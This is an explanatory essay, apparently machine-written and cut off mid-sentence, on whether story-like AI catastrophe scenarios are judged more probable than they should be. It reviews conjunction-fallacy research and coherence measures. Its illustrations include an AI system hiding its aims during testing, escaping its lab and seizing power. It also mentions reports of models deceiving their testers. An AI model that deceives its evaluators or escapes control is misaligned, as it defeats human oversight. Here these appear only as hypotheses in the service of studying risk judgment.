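# Narrative coherence and the judged probability of AI catastrophe scenarios

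## What would it mean for AI forecasts to favour good stories?

People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have no past AI catastrophes to count, so they reason from scenarios. A scenario describes a possible course of events that leads to an outcome. For example, an AI system might escape its developers' control and seize power, or governments and firms might gradually hand decisions to machines until people can no longer take them back. The forecaster then gives a judged probability, the number a person states for how likely something is, which may differ from the true chance. The outcome is usually an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future.

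In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) suggested that people's estimates could be distorted by good-story bias, a tendency to overrate the probability of futures that would make a good story and underrate dull ones. In AI forecasting, this bias could lead people to assign too much probability to a robot uprising and too little to a catastrophe with no central agent, turning point or climax. Most of the relevant psychology comes from experiments on other subjects, with students, jurors and political forecasters, so applying it to AI forecasts is largely an inference.

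### Story-likeness and two senses of coherence

Story-likeness is how far a scenario has the features of a story: causes that link the events, agents with motives, a turning point and an ending. It comes in degrees. In literary theory, Abbott's *Narrativity* (2011) reports a distinction between being a story at all and being "more or less prototypically storylike". In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, the psychologists Hastie and Pennington draw on their work on jurors to list the parts of a story: initiating events, goals, actions and consequences, in a particular causal arrangement. The scenario in which an AI seizes power fits this list easily, because the AI has a goal, it acts, and people find out too late. The slow handover has plenty of causes but few of the other parts. Each firm automates a little more because its competitors do, nobody aims at the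 result, and there is no particular date on which people lose control.

Narrative coherence is a narrower property. It is how well the events of a scenario fit together and explain one another. Toolan (2011), in *Coherence*, describes it as the qualities that lead a reader to judge that "everything fits", and begins the history of the concept with Aristotle, who held that moving or removing any incident in a good plot would disrupt the whole. Hastie and Pennington treat coherence as a combination of completeness, consistency and plausibility. Jurors become more confident in a verdict as their story improves in these respects, and less confident when a rival story is equally coherent. A scenario can be coherent but have little story-likeness. For example, an account of a harbour silting up over two centuries may fit together perfectly and still have no agent and no turning point.

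Probabilistic coherence, unlike narrative coherence, means that a set of probabilities follows the rules of probability. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain is probabilistically incoherent, however well they explain the weather. The terms are easy to confuse. The textbook chapter *Storytelling* explains that the communication scholar Walter Fisher used "narrative probability" to mean a story's coherence.

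Philosophers keep the two apart, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* spells out, and several have tried to put a number on coherence in the sense of mutual support. One measure, which Tomoji Shogenji proposed in 1999, is

coherence of A and B = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

A value of 1 means that the two events have no bearing on each other, and a higher value means that each makes the other more likely. If two rare events each have a 5% chance of happening and a 4% chance of happening together, their coherence is 0.04 / (0.05 × 0.05), or 16. Two tosses of a fair coin both land heads 25% of the time, so the coherence of the two heads is 0.25 / (0.5 × 0.5), or 1. The rare pair is sixteen times as coherent as the two heads but only about a sixth as probable. Philosophers have not agreed on a measure of coherence, but the rare pair also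 scores higher, by 0.67 to 0.33, on a rival measure that divides the chance that both events happen by the chance that at least one does.

Coherence can be evidence of truth. The philosopher C. I. Lewis pointed out in 1946 that when rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement makes it probable, because liars could have told so many other stories. A scenario usually has one author, who picked the parts because they fit, so their agreement lacks the independence that made the witnesses' agreement strong evidence. It may reflect real knowledge of causes, or only skill at writing. The difference between plausibility and truth is familiar in law. *A Twice-Told Tale* (Rideout, 2013), an article on storytelling by judges, opens with Bernard Jackson's remark that the plausibility of stories "has little to do with" whether they are true.

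### A chain and a set of routes

The most relevant rule of probability here is the conjunction rule: "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone or B alone. Every future in which an AI system copies itself out of a laboratory and then shuts down a power grid is also a future in which it copies itself out, so the two events together cannot be more probable than the copying alone. Judging "A and B" more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) illustrate why the mistake is tempting with the example of an attorney who fills in guesses about a motive. The guesses may strengthen the case by making it more coherent, although they can only lower its probability.

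Suppose a forecaster compares two ways that disaster could happen, with probabilities chosen only for illustration. In the first, seven steps must all happen: a company trains a system with a hidden aim, testers miss it, the company releases the system, the system gets money and computing power, it recruits helpers, it disables its opponents, and nobody stops it in time. If each step has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole chain is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. In the second, any one of ten independent routes is enough to cause disaster, and each has a 7% chance of happening. The chance that none of them happens is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%, so the chance of disaster is about 52%.

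At least one of the routes is more likely to happen than the whole chain, even though the chain reads as a story and the routes read as a list of long shots. Adding an eighth step at 90% would lower the chain's probability to 43%, even if that step improved the plot by explaining how the system found its helpers. Adding an eleventh route would raise the probability of at least one route happening to 55%, while making the list even duller.

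The result for the routes depends on their being independent. If all ten had the same hidden cause and so happened together or not at all, the total would be 7%; if no two could happen together, it would be 70%. A forecaster who adds up routes therefore has to know how far they overlap. The chain avoids this particular problem because each 90% already takes the earlier steps as given. Narrative coherence is a legitimate reason to raise these conditional probabilities, since a step that follows naturally from the last one is more likely than a step unconnected to it.

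People get such comparisons wrong even when there is no plot. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between gambles. Most preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles, a 48% chance, to betting on a single draw from a bag that was half red. Most also preferred a single even-odds draw to a bet on at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag with 10% red, a 52% chance. Both times they chose the worse bet because their sense of the odds stayed too close to the chance of red on one draw, which was 90% in the first case and 10% in the second. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that more experience with the component events made people's estimates correlate better with the true values but did not reduce the overestimation.

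People also overestimate the probability of long chains of marble draws, which contain no story. Some of what looks like a preference for stories may therefore be a general error about long chains, which would lead people to overestimate the probability of dull chains as readily as exciting ones.

Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. But they argued that forecasters who rely mainly on scenarios to set probabilities will favour an outcome reached through a sequence of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan.

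### The claim in Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Bostrom gave good-story bias one paragraph in a long paper on threats to all of humanity. He assumed that films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic. He had some reason to assume this, since much of what people hear about the future is fiction. But writers choose plots that people will enjoy, and enjoyable futures may not be likely. He asked readers when they had last seen a film in which humankind goes extinct without warning and with no successor. Such a film would be less fun to watch than one in which human heroes repel monsters or robot warriors, so the heroic future feels more familiar, although sudden extinction may be much more probable. Someone who suspects this bias in themselves should move some of their belief from the dramatic hypotheses to the boring ones.

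He expected the correction to shift probability towards existential risks that are hard to turn into a story that sells, and "possibly" to raise the total probability of existential risk. In his example the overrated story ends in victory, so the correction lowers the probability of rescue and raises that of extinction. If the overrated story were one in which the robots win, the same correction could lower the total. Good-story bias alone therefore does not show whether overall estimates are too high or too low.

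Bostrom's example of a boring scenario is a sudden extinction, so dull does not mean slow here. He put slow catastrophes, in which the things people value disappear gradually and irrevocably, in a separate category called whimpers. It is reasonable to extend his argument to a slow loss of human influence, which also lacks a struggle worth filming, but his example does not cover that case.

He also had no data on the influence of fiction. The studies he then cited concern other biases. In one example, about three quarters of motorists thought they were safer than the typical driver. He called the evidence on biases in risk estimation ambiguous, and warned that applying even firm findings about personal risks to existential ones would require care.

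A later forum post, *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future*, argues instead that predictions following the patterns of good fiction get more readers because they are more interesting. If so, a forecaster could fairly weigh every scenario they come across and still go wrong, because they never saw the dull ones.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) raised a similar worry, based on the conjunction fallacy, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. He wrote that adding a detail makes a hypothesis less probable but can make the story more plausible. People might therefore pay more for diplomacy to prevent a nanotechnological war by China than for a defence against nanotechnological attack from any source, although the defence covers more cases. He saw the same danger when someone offers five assurances that a technology poses no threat,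 and humanity could die out if even one proved false. If each has an independent 90% chance of holding, all five hold only 59% of the time. Vivid detail can therefore raise or lower the judged risk, depending on whether it describes the disaster or the safeguards.

Yudkowsky argued that extinction in the coming century could result from any of the known risks or from something nobody foresaw. He quoted the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who said that lawyers avoid arguing in their summations that "either this or that" could have happened. Yudkowsky thought futurists are tempted to do the same, because a list of alternatives makes for an "awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy".

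A blogger at The New Atlantis (2009), responding to a talk on these themes that year, objected that plausible does not mean probable, and called the conjunction fallacy a ridiculous example. The objection is fair for experiments that ask which account is more convincing, but weaker for experiments that use bets. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice came up in 20 rolls of a die, and 65% of the 125 who played for money chose a sequence that contained a shorter one on the same list. The shorter sequence would have won every time the longer one did, so it was the better bet however the students understood the word "probable".

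### Two claims under one name

Good-story bias would mean that forecasters give story-like scenarios too much probability and undramatic scenarios too little. If they only divided a fixed amount between dramatic and undramatic catastrophes, either error would imply the other, but they can also assign probability to a future with no catastrophe. Suppose the evidence supported 4% for a dramatic catastrophe and 4% for an undramatic one (all figures here are invented). Forecasters could then go wrong in several ways.

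| | Dramatic catastrophe | Undramatic catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evidence supports | 4% | 4% | 92% |
| Forecaster who only overrates the story | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Forecaster who only neglects the undramatic scenario | 4% | 1% | 95% |
| Forecaster who does both | 7% | 1% | 92% |

The total risk in this example should be 8%. A forecaster who only overrates the scenario that makes a good story puts it at 14%, and one who only neglects the undramatic scenario puts it at 5%. A forecaster who makes both mistakes arrives at the right total but prepares for the wrong disaster.

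An experiment can also support one of these claims without testing the other. If people give an outcome a higher probability when it comes with a plot, that may support the claim about stories, but it doesn't show whether they underestimate the probability of catastrophes that have no plot.

### Finding a bias before anything has happened

No existential catastrophe has occurred, so nobody can check forecasts of one against the result. There is also no single correct probability, because people with different knowledge may properly give different probabilities to the same event, as Tversky and Kahneman noted. Outside simple games of chance, probability theory only constrains how one person's probabilities relate to each other. Three kinds of evidence can still reveal a bias.

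One possible meaning is that forecasts break a rule of probability by rating a detailed scenario as more likely than a broader one that includes it. If somebody gives 5% to a war that begins with an AI error and 3% to a war that begins with any error, at least one of those numbers is wrong, whether or not a war happens. This test doesn't show whether the detailed version's number is too high or the broader version's is too low. It also applies only when one event includes the other, so a forecaster who gives a robot uprising 10% and a slow loss of human influence 1% has broken no rule. Even forecasts that follow every rule of probability can be far from the truth.

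Researchers can also look for a gap between wordings with a between-subjects design, in which people are randomly assigned to answer different versions of a question. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large for chance must come from the wording. Tversky and Kahneman did this in 1982 with professional forecasters. Those asked about an invasion followed by a diplomatic break rated it as more probable than others rated the break alone. Yudkowsky cites a study of business students due to travel to Bangkok. One group would pay $17.19 on average for terrorism insurance on the flight home, another $13.90 for cover on the flights both ways, and a third $7.44 for cover on the complete trip. These are prices, not probabilities, but the students offered less for cover that was worth more.

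A wording gap is ambiguous, because a longer question can carry information. People who read about an invasion learn of a route to the diplomatic break that the other group may never have thought of. If the group with the short question missed that route, their probability was too low, and the gap doesn't prove that the group with the story gave one that was too high. The same ambiguity applies to the catch-all, the "something else" option that covers every outcome not listed by name.

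The remaining kind of evidence is accuracy on questions that resolve. Of a hundred events to which a forecaster gives 10%, about ten should happen. If the story-like events among them happened less often than forecast, and the dull ones more often, the forecasts would show a good-story bias. Only this comparison with outcomes can show that a number is too high or too low. But questions that resolve within a few years are about elections, prices or the next AI model, so someone has to argue that the same habits of judgment apply to forecasts of human extinction. Tests for broken rules and wording gaps don't need that argument, because researchers can ask AI experts about the catastrophe itself now.

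## Do added details make an outcome seem more likely, even to professional forecasters?

Tversky and Kahneman tested the conjunction rule on more than 3,000 people, using dozens of problems about spelling, medicine, tennis, crime and diplomacy. Added details repeatedly made an outcome seem more likely. They designed the problems to produce this error, so the error rates they found measure how strong the effect can get, not how often people make it in ordinary life.

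Tversky and Kahneman found that people can judge a more specific category to be more common even when no story is involved. They asked one group of students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and asked another group about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter "ing" word has "n" in sixth place, so the "ing" words cannot be more numerous. Yet the median estimate was 13.4 for the "ing" words and 4.7 for the words with "n" in sixth place, because "ing" words such as "walking" come to mind more easily than words such as "present".

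### A detail that fits a description

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem describes a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Students read this sketch and ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One statement was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Among undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89% ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. So did 85% of doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school, who had taken advanced courses in probability.

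The error depended on the sketch of Linda's personality. When the problem said only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked "feminist bank teller" as less probable than "bank teller."

Tversky and Kahneman then made the relation between the two statements increasingly obvious. When given only those two statements, 85% of 142 undergraduates still judged the feminist bank teller more likely. When the plain statement read that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, 57% still rated it less likely. When asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. Training in statistics did help at this stage. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated both statements, 36% made the error. Training seems to help people apply the rule once they notice that one statement includes the other,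 but it did not help them notice this in a list of eight.

The students may have misread the question. *From is to ought, and back* lists the main possible misreadings. People may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, read "and" as "or", read "A and B" as "A, assuming B", or use "probable" in some everyday sense. Tversky and Kahneman checked several of these. In October 1980 they asked 93 people to rank possible results for Björn Borg, then the reigning Wimbledon champion, if he reached the 1981 final. Of these, 72% thought it more likely that he would lose the first set but win the match than that he would lose the first set. When other students marked which imaginary match results fitted each statement, nearly all of them read the statements in the strict logical sense, so the wording was clear enough, at least to them.

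Expert knowledge of the subject did not prevent the error either. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital internists problems that asked them to rank a patient's symptoms by likelihood. In one, a woman had a blood clot in the lung after an operation. Shortness of breath is typical of this condition, and partial paralysis is very unusual. On average across five such problems, 91% of the physicians ranked the typical and unusual symptoms together above the unusual symptom alone. Sixty of the 62 who answered a follow-up question said they had taken each symptom to be one among possibly several, which rules out the most obvious misreading, that it was the patient's only symptom. In a separate discussion, most of 24 physicians seemed surprised and dismayed to have made such an elementary mistake.

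### A detail that supplies a cause

In the Linda problem, Linda's feminism fits the description of her, unlike her job at a bank, but it doesn't explain why she works there. The details in an AI scenario usually do explain how the outcome comes about. Tversky and Kahneman treated such cases separately, because the added event makes the outcome itself more likely.

Researchers told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of adult men, and 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. The researchers then removed the link between age and heart attacks by splitting the two facts between unrelated men, so that Mr F. had the heart attack and a Mr G. was over 55. Each fact was as probable as before, but only 29% of 90 students made the error. The link between the facts therefore accounted for about half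 of the errors, and something else must explain the rest.

Linked events can also produce a stronger form of the error, in which people judge a combination more likely than each of its parts. In the Linda problem, people usually ranked "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" and below "feminist". But in a problem about a student training to run a mile, 48% of 96 students thought the combination of a fast second half and a finish in under four minutes was more likely than either event.

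Adding a motive can also make an outcome seem more likely. In one problem, 171 students ranked four possible conclusions of a police investigation into a businessman with a smuggling conviction. Half the students saw the possibility that he had killed an employee, and the others saw that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. The murder with a motive got an average rank of 2.90, where 1 is the most probable, and the plain murder got 3.17. These averages are close, but 50% of the students who saw the motive ranked that murder above the possibility that the man was a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who saw the plain murder. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to raise the judged probability when it is a reasonable explanation, is fairly likely in itself, and is not the first thing that comes to mind.

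They also tested forecasts of real events. In April 1982, 245 students estimated the chances of several events in the following year. Some judged the chance of a flood in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others judged the chance of a Californian earthquake that would cause a flood with as many deaths. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, even though an earthquake in California is only one possible cause of such a flood.

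### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman repeated the exercise with 115 participants at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts at companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their jobs. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. Each forecaster also answered one of two versions of a question about American oil consumption.

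| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Deadly flood: 2.2% | Earthquake causing a deadly flood: 3.1% | 1.4 |
| Forecasters | Suspension of relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension of relations: 0.47% | 3.4 |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and 30% fall in consumption: 0.36% | 1.6 |

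These averages are geometric means, which give less weight to a few very high answers than ordinary averages do. The forecasters chose from nine preset values, starting with "less than .01%", 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%. The typical answer about diplomatic relations therefore moved by roughly one step, from near 0.1% to near 0.5%. That change is large as a ratio but is a third of a percentage point in absolute terms. None of the three differences is likely to be due to chance.

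Tversky and Kahneman guessed that the oil effect was smaller because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. If so, a detail makes an outcome seem more likely mainly when readers would not have thought of it on their own.

### What a difference between groups can show

Each forecaster in Istanbul judged only one version of a question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Tversky and Kahneman used the word "fallacy" only when one person saw both "A and B" and A and rated "A and B" as more likely. They called a difference between groups a conjunction error.

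The mention of Poland may simply have reminded people of a possible cause they had overlooked. A forecaster might first give a break in relations a 0.1% chance, then give an invasion followed by a break 0.5%, and, if asked next about a break for any reason, give that 0.6%. This forecaster never holds two contradictory estimates at the same time, but many such forecasters, split into two groups, would produce the Istanbul result.

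If every forecaster would have rated "invasion and break" no more likely than "break", the average for "invasion and break" would also have been no higher, apart from chance. It was higher, so at least some forecasters would have rated "invasion and break" as more likely than "break" if they had judged each version without having seen the other. The experiment cannot show which forecasters these were, or that they would have kept both numbers after seeing the two versions together.

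This limitation matters less in practice than it may seem because, as Tversky and Kahneman argued, people seldom see both versions of a question in ordinary life. An analyst concentrates on one event and has little reason to look for a broader event that should be at least as probable. Someone who reads a detailed account of an AI takeover and then estimates its probability is in the same position.

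### The dispute over wording

Much of the later argument concerned how researchers ask the question. When students estimated the percentage of men who had had a heart attack and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When students estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% did. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer proposed that asking about numbers of people can reduce or even eliminate such errors. He and Ralph Hertwig found no effect when the same participants estimated how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each description. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that the effect returned when separate groups judged the two descriptions.

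Hertwig suspected that the ambiguity of the word "and" affected people's answers. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites both groups, not just the people who belong to both. Similarly, "bank tellers and active feminists" could mean all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, a larger group than the bank tellers alone. In Munich, he asked three groups of 30 students how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted a description. The averages were 132 for bank tellers, 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 for bank tellers "who are" active in the feminist movement.

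Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to design experiments together to settle the matter, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) asked separate groups of students how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. They asked the same about James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, whose profile suggests an artist more than a Republican. Kahneman expected the conjunction effect to survive the wording "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read as everyone who is either a bank teller or a feminist, while Hertwig expected it to vanish. The three experiments differed in how many other categories, such as high school teachers, each student also had to judge.

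| Average estimate out of 100 | One other category | No other category | Five other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda: bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Linda: "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Linda: "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| James: Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 |
| James: "and" artists | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 |
| James: "and are" artists | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 |

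When the page listed one other category, the effect appeared for Linda in both wordings, but for James it did not exceed chance in either. The researchers suspected that this was because the gap between James's two categories was smaller. Students thought 41 in 100 people like him were artists and 29 were Republicans, compared with 58 feminists and 25 bank tellers for Linda. Hertwig then proposed removing the other category, and the effect disappeared for "and are" but remained for "and", as his theory predicted. Kahneman proposed adding five categories and having the students rank them first, and the effect returned for both wordings and both characters. Each man's experiment supported his view, but neither had foreseen how much the other items on the page would matter.

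In this case, the gap seems to have opened because the estimate for the plain description fell, not because the estimate for the detailed one rose. Between the experiment with no other categories and the one with five, the estimate for bank tellers fell from 21.4 to 14.3, while the estimate for those who "are feminists" barely changed. The students came from different universities, so the comparison is rough.

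Hertwig drew a general warning from this about comparing groups, citing the psychologist Michael Birnbaum's paper *How to Show That 9 > 221*. When one group rates the size of the number 9 and another rates 221, the first group can give the higher rating, because each group compares its number with different ones. The warning applies less to the forecasters in Istanbul, who chose among stated percentages, than to people who mark a scale from "unlikely" to "likely".

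### How much the error rate varies

Studies have found the conjunction fallacy for more than 40 years, but how often people commit it varies widely. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, report that people make the error 80% of the time or more for some events and very rarely for others. Rates can also differ widely for the same problem. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, gave psychology undergraduates at one university the problems about Linda, Bill (who fits the stereotype of a dull accountant but might play jazz) and a similar character called Ollie. Depending on the character, between 22% and 37% of students made the error in the first study, 40% to 45% in the second, and 67% to 74% in the third. All three studies used the same scale from 0 to 100, and Marshall and Meins could not explain the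 variation.

Their way of counting errors makes the highest figures less impressive. They counted an error whenever someone rated "A and B" above A, above B, or above both. Someone who wrote down three different numbers at random would put "A and B" lowest only a third of the time, and so would make the error two-thirds of the time. The rates in the third study are close to that.

Carelessness is a harder explanation to defend for a comparison within Marshall and Meins's second study. Participants first judged statements about four characters knowing only their names, and between 13% and 21% made the error, depending on the character. After the same people read descriptions of the characters, between 40% and 49% made it. In the third study, participants were also asked to think aloud, and the average fell from 2.11 errors in three problems to 1.82. But everyone thought aloud in the second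 half of the session, on new problems, so practice or easier problems could explain the drop.

Most of these problems concern fictional people, but Miao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used real future events in *Political Identity and Conjunction Fallacy*. Starting two days before the 2024 American presidential election, they asked 1,148 American adults for the probability that Trump or Harris would win, that unemployment or the country's health ranking would get better or worse, and that pairs of these things would happen. Each person judged both the pairs and their parts, so anyone who rated a pair as more likely than one of its parts contradicted their own answers. Participants rated the pair more than five points above one of its parts in more than 60% of judgments when they would welcome both outcomes or neither, and in just under 30% when they would welcome only one.

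Participants also priced bets that paid $5 if an event or a pair of events happened, and the researchers paid out on one randomly chosen decision. Between 42% and 44% of the prices for matching pairs were higher than the price for one of the events alone, compared with 32% to 33% for mismatched pairs. Matching therefore still has an effect when money is at stake, though a smaller one. For another group, Miao and colleagues replaced the economic outcome with whether a digit in the statistics would be odd or even. Between about a quarter and two fifths of the probability judgments still contained the error, so much of it occurs even when the added detail is meaningless.

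Financial incentives and discussion can reduce the error. In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) report that mild incentives lowered the error rate on the Linda problem well below Tversky and Kahneman's figures. The rate also fell sharply when participants could consult one another, especially in groups of three. They concluded that such errors may matter little for real economic decisions. That conclusion is reasonable when several people discuss a decision while comparing the alternatives, but it is weaker for someone who judges a single scenario alone and may see nothing that reveals the mistake.

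### Evidence on other professionals

Researchers have also tested the effect on physicians. *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* counts three published studies in which physicians or medical students judged a typical and an unusual symptom together more probable than the unusual symptom alone. These problems are more like the Linda problem than a forecast, because the typical symptom fits the disease but doesn't cause the unusual one. The article also describes a more common situation, in which a treatment succeeds only if two or more steps all succeed, and physicians have to combine the probabilities. This is closer to the reasoning behind many AI scenarios.

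Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, studied superforecasters, generalists who had ranked among the most accurate 2% in tournaments on world politics. The superforecasters did as well as or better than ordinary forecasters and undergraduates on laboratory tests of probabilistic coherence. The tests covered how people update on evidence and which information they choose to collect, but none had participants judge the probability of a conjunction. Superforecasters may be less prone to judging an outcome more likely because it has added details, but these results don't establish that.

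The forecasters in the Istanbul experiment are still the closest match to the people who estimate AI risk, but the experiment consists of two problems given to one group in 1982. It shows that professional analysts can give a higher probability to an outcome with a cause than their colleagues give to the outcome alone. It gives no basis for expecting a particular error rate among AI experts, especially not the 85% to 90% from the Linda problem, which involves neither forecasting nor causal explanation. The experiment also didn't test undramatic scenarios, since a sharp rise in oil prices and an invasion of Poland are both sudden events that explain what follows.

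## Is it the coherence of the story that raises the estimate?

The coherence of a story probably raises some estimates, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people also overestimate the probability of combinations whose parts are unrelated. Psychologists have proposed several other causes, including random errors in memory and the new information that a detail can carry, but they have not agreed on an answer. In *The conjunction fallacy in perception*, Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger call the cognitive roots of the conjunction fallacy unclear and note that most experiments use stories that leave room for interpretation.

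The cause matters for AI forecasts. If coherence raises estimates, forecasters will overrate any catastrophe described as a coherent sequence of events. If random error raises them, forecasters will overrate very unlikely events in general. If forecasters learn something new from the details, the higher estimate may be right.

### Coherence as the thing people judge

Jönsson and Shogenji (2019), in *A unified account of the conjunction fallacy by coherence*, proposed that the fallacy depends on how well the statements fit together. They built on Shogenji's measure of coherence.

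Suppose that over the next ten years there is a 20% chance that somebody steals a powerful AI model, a 10% chance that somebody uses AI to shut down a national power grid, and an 8% chance of both. The coherence of the pair is 0.08 / (0.2 × 0.1) = 4, which means the two events are four times as likely to happen together as they would be if they were unrelated. The pair is still less likely than either event alone, so anyone who judges its probability by how well the events seem to fit together will rate it too highly.

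Most conjunction problems also have a description that people read first. In *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy*, Trpin and Hartmann (2024) work out that, for these problems, the coherence account predicts an error when the added detail makes the description and the plain statement together more likely by a larger factor than the description makes the plain statement more likely. Linda's description makes it no more likely, and perhaps less likely, that she is a bank teller. Her feminism makes the combination of that description and that job more likely, so the account predicts the error. It also predicts the error for Mr F., because being over 55 makes a heart attack more likely, while being picked at random by researchers has no bearing on it.

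This account alone does not imply a good-story bias. The steps in a slow handover of decisions to machines also support one another, since competition leads firms to automate and automation leaves fewer people able to do the work. A writer who sets out these links produces a coherent scenario with no villain or climax, and the account predicts that readers will overrate its probability too. Readers would overrate undramatic catastrophes less than dramatic ones only if people usually describe the undramatic ones as lists of separate trends.

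*Coherence and the Conjunction Fallacy* (2025) examines the same proposal for problems in which people learn of one event and then judge whether a second event is more probable alone or together with a third. Trpin and Hartmann argue that coherence gives the wrong prediction in some cases. In their example, people learn that an egg has hatched and say which is more probable: that a hen sat on the egg, or that the egg was fertilised and a hen sat on it. Trpin and Hartmann expect most people to choose the pair, because fertilisation helps to explain the chick. They assume that a hen is 80% likely to sit on a fertilised egg and 20% likely to sit on an unfertilised one, and that an egg hatches 80% of the time with a hen and 5% without. If one egg in twenty is fertilised, the coherence of the hatching with the hen alone is 3.60. Adding fertilisation lowers it to 3.54, on a version of the measure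 that Jönsson and Shogenji adjusted for sets of three. The coherence account therefore predicts that people will not make the error of choosing the pair.

The egg is an awkward example, because an unfertilised egg can't hatch. Anyone who knows this should give the two hypotheses the same probability. Trpin and Hartmann accept that a real experiment might need different material, and they are only predicting what most people would choose.

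Their own proposal is that people judge how well some statements explain others. To measure this, they compare how coherent a hypothesis is with the evidence (call this a) and how coherent it would be with the opposite of the evidence (b):

explanatory power = (a − b) / (a + b).

A hypothesis that is three times as coherent with what happened as with its opposite scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1), or 0.5. On this view, a hidden aim makes an AI takeover seem more likely because it explains why a machine would seize power. The theory may be too flexible, since whoever applies it has to decide which statements explain which. For Linda, Trpin and Hartmann treat her description as the explanation of her job and her politics. For the student training to run a mile, they treat his past times and a fast second half as the explanation of his finishing time. They have not yet tested the theory on people.

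### Support from the evidence, or relevance to the topic

Another group of psychologists, led by Katya Tentori, argued in 2013 that people confuse the probability of a statement with its support, meaning how much the evidence changes that probability. In Trpin and Hartmann's illustrative figures, Linda has a 10% chance of being a bank teller if her description is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Her chance of being a feminist bank teller is 6% if the description is true and 2% if it is false. The description therefore raises the probability that she is a feminist bank teller and lowers the probability that she is a bank teller, although the feminist bank teller is still the less likely of the two.

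This account predicts that a detail will cause errors only if the evidence supports it, no matter how likely the detail is on its own. Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, describe how Tentori's group tested this. Participants read about a man with a degree in violin performance and judged whether he was an expert mountaineer. Some combinations added that he gave music lessons, and others added that he owned an umbrella. Most people own umbrellas, but having a violin degree doesn't affect whether someone owns one. Participants made the error more often when the added detail was the music lessons.

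Unlike the umbrella, the music lessons also fit the topic. Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2025) pointed out in *The conjunction fallacy* that the earlier experiments had not separated support from relevance to the question under discussion. In two experiments of their own, they made the added detail relevant without changing its probability or the support for it, and people made the error more often. Relevance therefore has its own effect. This doesn't show that support has no effect, but it weakens the evidence that it does.

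Fisk and colleagues tested the support account more directly. They asked 80 students and university staff to judge the probabilities in five problems, including Linda and the violinist, and then to rate how far each piece of information strengthened or weakened each statement. People who saw more support for the added detail gave that detail a higher probability. But they were not significantly more likely to commit the fallacy and did not give the combination a significantly higher probability. Fisk and colleagues had chosen details with some support in all five problems, so they compared stronger support with weaker support and had no equivalent of the umbrella. Support might still matter when the alternative is no support.

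In AI scenarios, support and relevance nearly always occur together. For example, a writer might add that a system behaved well in testing while hiding its aims. This detail is on topic and fits reports of models deceiving their testers, so both accounts predict that it will raise the estimate. Neither predicts a rise if the writer adds that the country will hold an election in the same decade, even though the election is almost certain.

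### Random error without any story

Costello and Watts offer an explanation in which the plot has no special role. They assume that people estimate a probability by recalling a sample of past episodes and counting those that contain the event. Now and then people misread an episode. With a small probability d, they count an episode that lacks the event, or miss one that contains it. If the true probability is P, they correctly count a share (1 − d)P of the episodes and wrongly count a share d(1 − P). Adding these gives

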